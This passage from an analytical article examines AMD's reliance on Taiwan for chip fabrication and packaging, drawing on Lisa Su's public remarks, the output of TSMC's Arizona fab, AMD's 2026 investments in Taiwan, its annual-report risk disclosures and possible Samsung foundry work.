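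One of the hosts in Washington asked Su how much time there would be if a disruption, "for whatever reason", stopped chips from coming out of Taiwan's factories, and what the global effects would be. She said companies wanted to keep reserves for such times, "but it's months. It's not years."

This was her most direct public answer of the year about losing Taiwan, and it is consistent with the industry's confidential estimate of how long inventories would last. She did not answer the second half of the question, about the effect on the world, and the hosts moved on to data centers without pressing her.

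A few minutes earlier, Su had held up an MI355, then AMD's latest Instinct accelerator, and said it took about nine months to build. If production in Taiwan stopped today and another fab started making the same chip tomorrow, with the design and everything else ready, the first finished accelerators would arrive in about nine months. Reserves could easily run out before then, so a second location protects AMD's supply only if it is already making the chips AMD would lose.

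### What Arizona made

By this test, production in Arizona protected AMD's supply of processors to some extent but hardly protected its supply of accelerators. Su told the Washington audience that the Arizona chips were "four nanometer", correcting a host who had said two. The MI355 she was holding combined 3nm and 6nm silicon, so a 4nm line could not make any of it. Its successor, the MI455X, uses 2nm and 3nm silicon.

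Nvidia was better placed because its Blackwell accelerators used a 4nm process. TrendForce reported that they were already in production in Phoenix in April 2025. AMD had moved its accelerators to a newer node sooner, so it had nothing comparable for the Arizona fab to make.

Reports differed on when AMD's production in Arizona began. Thubron wrote that the site was already making Ryzen 9000 chips in January 2025. In her Senate testimony in May, Su counted AMD among the first partners "producing leading-edge chips" there. On July 23 she said on stage that "we did get our first chips out". Bloomberg reported the same day, however, that AMD expected its first chips from Arizona by the end of the year.

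These statements are consistent if "first chips" had two meanings. A fab makes sample chips long before it delivers a product. AMD tests the samples, then TSMC starts production wafers, which spend some months in the fab before packaging and final testing. The chips of early 2025 would then be samples and early runs, and those due by year-end would be the first that AMD could sell. Thubron took the year-end date to mean the arrival of the first "customer-shippable lots". Bloomberg did not explain the distinction, but no other reading makes sense of Su's two remarks, made on the same day.

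AMD also planned to move up to 2nm production in Arizona, particularly for Venice, according to TrendForce's *AMD CEO Says TSMC Arizona Chips Cost Up to 20% More* (2025). In May 2026, AMD (2026) announced that Venice production was ramping up in Taiwan, with only "future plans" to do the same in Arizona. As of late 2026, the AMD products with a known link to Arizona are the fifth-generation EPYC and Ryzen 9000 processors, with Venice, also a processor, to follow. There is no sign that TSMC makes Instinct accelerators there.

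Even the EPYC processors are not made entirely in America. Each combines 4nm chiplets, which do the computing, with a 6nm chiplet that handles data going in and out, and the Arizona fab doesn't make 6nm chips. If Taiwan were cut off, AMD could still get computing chiplets from Phoenix, but it couldn't finish any processors once its stock of 6nm chiplets ran out. AMD could prepare fairly cheaply by stockpiling them, but Su has not said whether it does.

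The chiplets also have to cross the Pacific to be packaged. EPYC's packaging is simpler than an accelerator's, and AMD's joint ventures with Tongfu can do it in Asia outside Taiwan. This would help after an earthquake in Taiwan, but in a war with China, AMD could hardly count on plants in China or on a partner with a Chinese parent company.

For some time, the United States will have little of the advanced packaging that accelerators need. TSMC's extra $100 billion for Arizona, which Su welcomed in her answers to Cantwell, included two advanced packaging plants. Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, broke ground on its own Arizona site in October 2025 and planned to start production in early 2028. To make an Instinct accelerator without Taiwan, AMD would need one of these packaging plants running, American fabs producing at 3nm and 2nm, and memory from South Korea.

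## 2026: more investment in Taiwan and the question of war

On May 21, 2026, AMD (2026) announced investments of more than $10 billion "across the Taiwan ecosystem", including packaging companies, parts makers and server builders. AMD was paying to expand high-end packaging in Asia a year after Su had told senators that having most of it there was a growing risk.

### What the $10 billion pays for

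AMD said the money was for closer partnerships and more advanced packaging for AI systems. It did not break the sum down or say how long it would take to spend it. AMD's revenue in 2025 was $34.6 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, so $10 billion would come to about a tenth of that revenue each year if spent over three years, or about 3 percent if spent over ten.

AMD also did not explain what it counts as an investment. In the risk section of its annual filing, AMD wrote that it may buy equipment and materials for its packaging companies to use, and that it has prepaid some suppliers and made long-term purchase commitments to others. If the $10 billion includes such commitments, AMD would have spent some of that money on parts anyway.

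According to the release, AMD's packaging method is called elevated fanout bridge, or EFB. In the original form of CoWoS, the chips sit on an interposer that spans all of them. A bridge is a much smaller piece of silicon that connects two neighboring chips where they meet, so the finest wiring goes only where it is needed. AMD is developing EFB on round wafers with two Taiwanese companies, ASE and SPIL (Siliconware Precision, which already packages AMD chips). It has also qualified a version built on rectangular panels with a third, PTI. Panels can hold more packages at a time and waste less space at the edges, which should make each package cheaper if the yield is good.

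Three of the other partners, Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus, make substrates. Wiwynn, Wistron, Inventec and the American company Sanmina are helping to build Helios racks.

AMD linked EFB to Venice, its next server processor, and not to its Instinct accelerators. Companies other than TSMC can therefore package Venice, so it does not have to compete with accelerators for TSMC's scarce CoWoS capacity. TSMC's Arizona plant had given AMD a second location, but these additional packaging companies are in Taiwan. They help when TSMC's packaging lines are full, but not when an earthquake or a blockade stops work across Taiwan.

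Su justified the investment by pointing to demand. She said in the release that customers were "rapidly scaling AI infrastructure" and that working with Taiwan's companies would help them install it faster. She did not mention resilience. At a forum in Taipei the next day, she asked whether the industry should be investing so much and answered that the demand was "definitely real", according to FTV News' *AMD CEO Lisa Su talks AI industry trends, opportunities for Taiwan* (2026). She compared the AI boom to a baseball game in its third inning.

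She also marveled that no other place had so much of the semiconductor industry in a "very, very small area". She meant this as praise, but the same concentration also creates supply risk. She said about other suppliers that AMD was "always considering" the best options "but right now, we're very, very happy with our partnership with TSMC".

### October: more supply and longer plans

Su returned to Taipei on October 6. She met executives from Foxconn, Quanta, Acer and Asus in the morning and left for TSMC in Hsinchu in the afternoon, 吳 (2026) reported for Taiwan's Central News Agency in *談台海衝突應變 蘇姿丰：台灣對半導體供應鏈至關重要*. Demand for computing chips still exceeded supply, and AMD would invest more in Taiwan's supply chain, according to Focus Taiwan's *AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026).

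She did not say how much more. The headline of MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026) suggests a far larger sum, but the article mentions only that she repeated the spring pledge of $10 billion. She also said AMD would "substantially increase" its chip supply in 2027, but the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026), gives no figure.

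When reporters asked about technology companies that were thinking of building their own fabs, Su said AMD would keep its "asset-light" model and stay fabless. She said AMD now planned three to five years ahead with its partners, up from one or two, so that all the capacity would be ready at the same time. This makes sense for accelerators, which need wafers, packaging and memory together.

Longer plans could also help with the complaint from Biden's officials that foundries could not build in America without customers. But Su did not say whether AMD's plans included a promise to buy anything. If they did, AMD was also committing itself further into the future to its existing partners, most of them in Taiwan.

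### The question about a conflict

At the same session, reporters pressed Su on whether AMD was drawing up contingency plans with its Taiwanese partners for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to 吳, she replied that "geographic diversity" was good for running a business, but that Taiwan was "absolutely critical" to the semiconductor supply chain and "very, very critical to AMD". 吳 quotes only those three phrases in Su's original English and paraphrases the rest of the exchange in Chinese.

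Other accounts of the session concentrated on business. *來台鞏固供應鏈！蘇姿丰：產能上升 但未來需求更多* (鍾, 2026) led with rising capacity and even faster-rising demand. AsiaOne and MarketWatch did not mention the conflict question. MarketWatch wrote that Su was "at pains to emphasize how important Taiwan was to AMD". Her emphasis fits the answer 吳 reported, and there is little reason to doubt the exchange took place. Still, a fuller transcript might show that she said more between the quoted phrases.

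Their accounts of another question differ in wording, which changes how Su's answer reads. Reuters had reported the week before that TSMC was considering an investment in Texas, where AMD has a large operation. In AsiaOne's version, reporters asked whether TSMC had discussed this with AMD, and Su "did not answer directly". In 吳's version, they asked what TSMC capacity in Texas would mean for AMD. Su thanked TSMC for its efforts to expand, praised its Arizona fab and said she hoped it would add capacity around the world. Her answer is reasonable if the question was worded as 吳 reported it, but evasive if AsiaOne's version is correct.

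If 吳 reported the conflict question accurately, it was a yes-or-no question, and Su answered neither yes nor no. She did not say whether AMD had a plan, which products it would try to make elsewhere, or how long its inventory would last. Read charitably, her answer was geographic diversity, since making chips in Arizona is a form of preparation. But no Instinct accelerators are made in Arizona, and the processors made there still need parts and packaging from Asia.

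Su already knew the subject from the classified briefing she attended in 2023. She had answered more openly in Washington in July 2025, when a host asked about losing Taiwan's chips but did not mention war.

Su had good reasons to be cautious in Taipei. Any plan made with TSMC would be confidential, and confirming one would have made headlines on the day she was visiting the company. Saying that AMD had no plan would have alarmed investors. Her answer is therefore poor evidence that AMD has no plan.

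### What AMD tells investors

AMD is blunter in its annual report, filed in February 2026, than Su is in public.

| Subject | Su in Taipei, 2026 | AMD's annual report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict over Taiwan | Geographic diversity is good, and Taiwan is "absolutely critical" | "Geopolitical changes between China and Taiwan" could disrupt its foundries and other suppliers there and do material harm to its business |
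| Reliance on TSMC | AMD is "very, very happy" with the partnership | AMD's business could suffer materially if TSMC cannot make enough wafers at 7nm or below |
| Other suppliers | AMD is "always considering" the best options | AMD might not find another supplier in time for a given product |

According to the report, AMD also has no long-term commitment contracts with some of its manufacturers, which only have to supply what its existing purchase orders require. They could put other customers first, raise prices at short notice or stop deliveries. The report does not specify whether TSMC is one of them.

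AMD also wrote that nearly all assembly and final testing of its products takes place in China, Malaysia and Taiwan. In a war between China and Taiwan, AMD could lose access to two of those three places at once, and Malaysia would have to do far more of the work.

The difference between the report and Su's remarks comes largely from the law. Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* notes that American securities rules require a risk section in a public company's annual report. If AMD left out a danger that a reasonable investor would want to know about, and its shares then collapsed, shareholders could sue. A 1995 law also gives companies a defense against lawsuits over wrong predictions if meaningful cautions accompanied the predictions. AMD invoked that law in its release about the $10 billion and referred readers to its filings for the risks.

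The law doesn't require executives to answer a reporter's question about the same danger, but a misleading answer can get the company into trouble. The safest course is therefore to disclose the risk in the filing and say little about it elsewhere.

For the same reason, the warning about Taiwan does not show that AMD thinks a war is likely. The same section of the report also warns of volcanic eruptions. The warning does not answer the question from Taipei either, because the passage on China and Taiwan mentions no response plan. The report describes one for cyberattacks because a separate rule requires companies to explain how they manage that risk.

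### Does the new money add to the risk?

The case against the Taiwan investment starts from Su's own argument that it is dangerous to have everything in one place. On that view, AMD should spend its money elsewhere, above all on packaging, where it has so few alternatives. Later products also tend to use the same packaging lines, because AMD and its partners have already qualified them. AMD plans to have TSMC make some Venice wafers in Arizona, but the packaging partners it named for Venice are Taiwanese. Unless AMD qualifies EFB outside Taiwan, the Arizona wafers will have to go there for packaging.

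The best defense of investing more in Taiwan is that AMD needs packaging now and Taiwan can add it soonest. The engineers, substrate makers and existing lines are already there, while Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona will not start production until early 2028. AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027 and is securing wafers, substrates, packaging and memory to support that growth, according to 박's (2026) report on the company's third-quarter earnings call, *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정*. If AMD waited for American packaging, it would lose sales to Nvidia, and the supply of its existing chips would be no safer.

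AMD can invest more in Taiwan and still diversify its supply. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AMD chips pass through Taiwan, and that AMD then doubles its output to 200, of which 170 pass through Taiwan. Taiwan's share would fall from 90 to 85 percent, and a cutoff would leave AMD with 30 chips instead of 10. But AMD would also lose 170 chips instead of 90, and it would have the customers, staff and debts of a larger business. Su could truthfully say that AMD's supply had become more diversified, even though the company had more to lose.

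The defense is convincing for 2027, when AMD has no quicker way to get what it needs, but much weaker for 2029 to 2031, which Su's longer plans now cover. That is enough time to build and qualify packaging lines in other countries, so speed is no longer a reason to choose Taiwan. Without a schedule for the $10 billion, nobody outside AMD can tell how much of it the defense applies to.

### Samsung and Intel

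Samsung is the most likely second supplier of AMD's advanced chips. It already makes some of AMD's programmable logic chips, which customers can reconfigure after purchase, but none of AMD's latest processors or accelerators. In March 2026 the two companies signed a memorandum under which Samsung would supply HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, for AMD's MI455X. They would also look for ways to work together on foundry production.

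Su went from Taipei to South Korea, where on October 7 she met the country's two big memory makers, first SK Hynix and then Samsung, spending three hours and 16 minutes at Samsung's offices in Seoul. When reporters asked about progress on foundry work, she said the partnership was very broad overall and gave no details of any contract, according to 권 and 황 (2026), in *AMD 리사 수, 삼성서 3시간16분…전영현과 'AI 동맹' 확대 논의[종합]*. 권 and 황 noted that AMD had not settled on using Samsung's foundry and that the head of that business was reportedly not at the dinner.

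They also cited a forecast from Eugene Investment & Securities, a Korean brokerage, that Samsung would make gaming graphics chips and laptop and server processors for AMD on its 2nm process in the first half of 2028. This is not a confirmed order, although the date matches the earlier report of talks. The forecast does not include Instinct accelerators. If the forecast is right, AMD will try another foundry on products where a bad result would do less damage and keep its accelerators at TSMC.

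*Samsung to reportedly make AMD, Nvidia HBM base dies* (Wang, 2026) relays Korean reports that Samsung plans to make base dies for AMD accelerators at its second plant in Taylor, Texas, and that AMD would take most of the plant's planned output. A base die is the bottom chip in a stack of high-bandwidth memory and connects the stack to the processor. Samsung has not confirmed the orders, and *Samsung prepares HBM chip factory for AMD and Nvidia in Texas* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives 2030 as the expected start of production. AMD would still need TSMC to make the processor itself.

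Samsung has some leverage because memory is so scarce. It reportedly hopes to turn its memory sales to AMD into foundry orders (Tom's Hardware, *AMD seeks 'broader partnership' with Samsung*). AMD would then rely less on TSMC, but it would depend on Samsung for processors as well as memory. It might also have to compete for Samsung's manufacturing capacity, because Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung too (Lee, *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, December 2, 2026). As Lee's title indicates, Samsung's chances depend on what share of its 2nm chips work.

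In February 2026, AMD listed TSMC, GlobalFoundries, Samsung and Taiwan's UMC as its foundries, but not Intel. The list covers only companies that were already making AMD's wafers, so it does not rule out talks with Intel.
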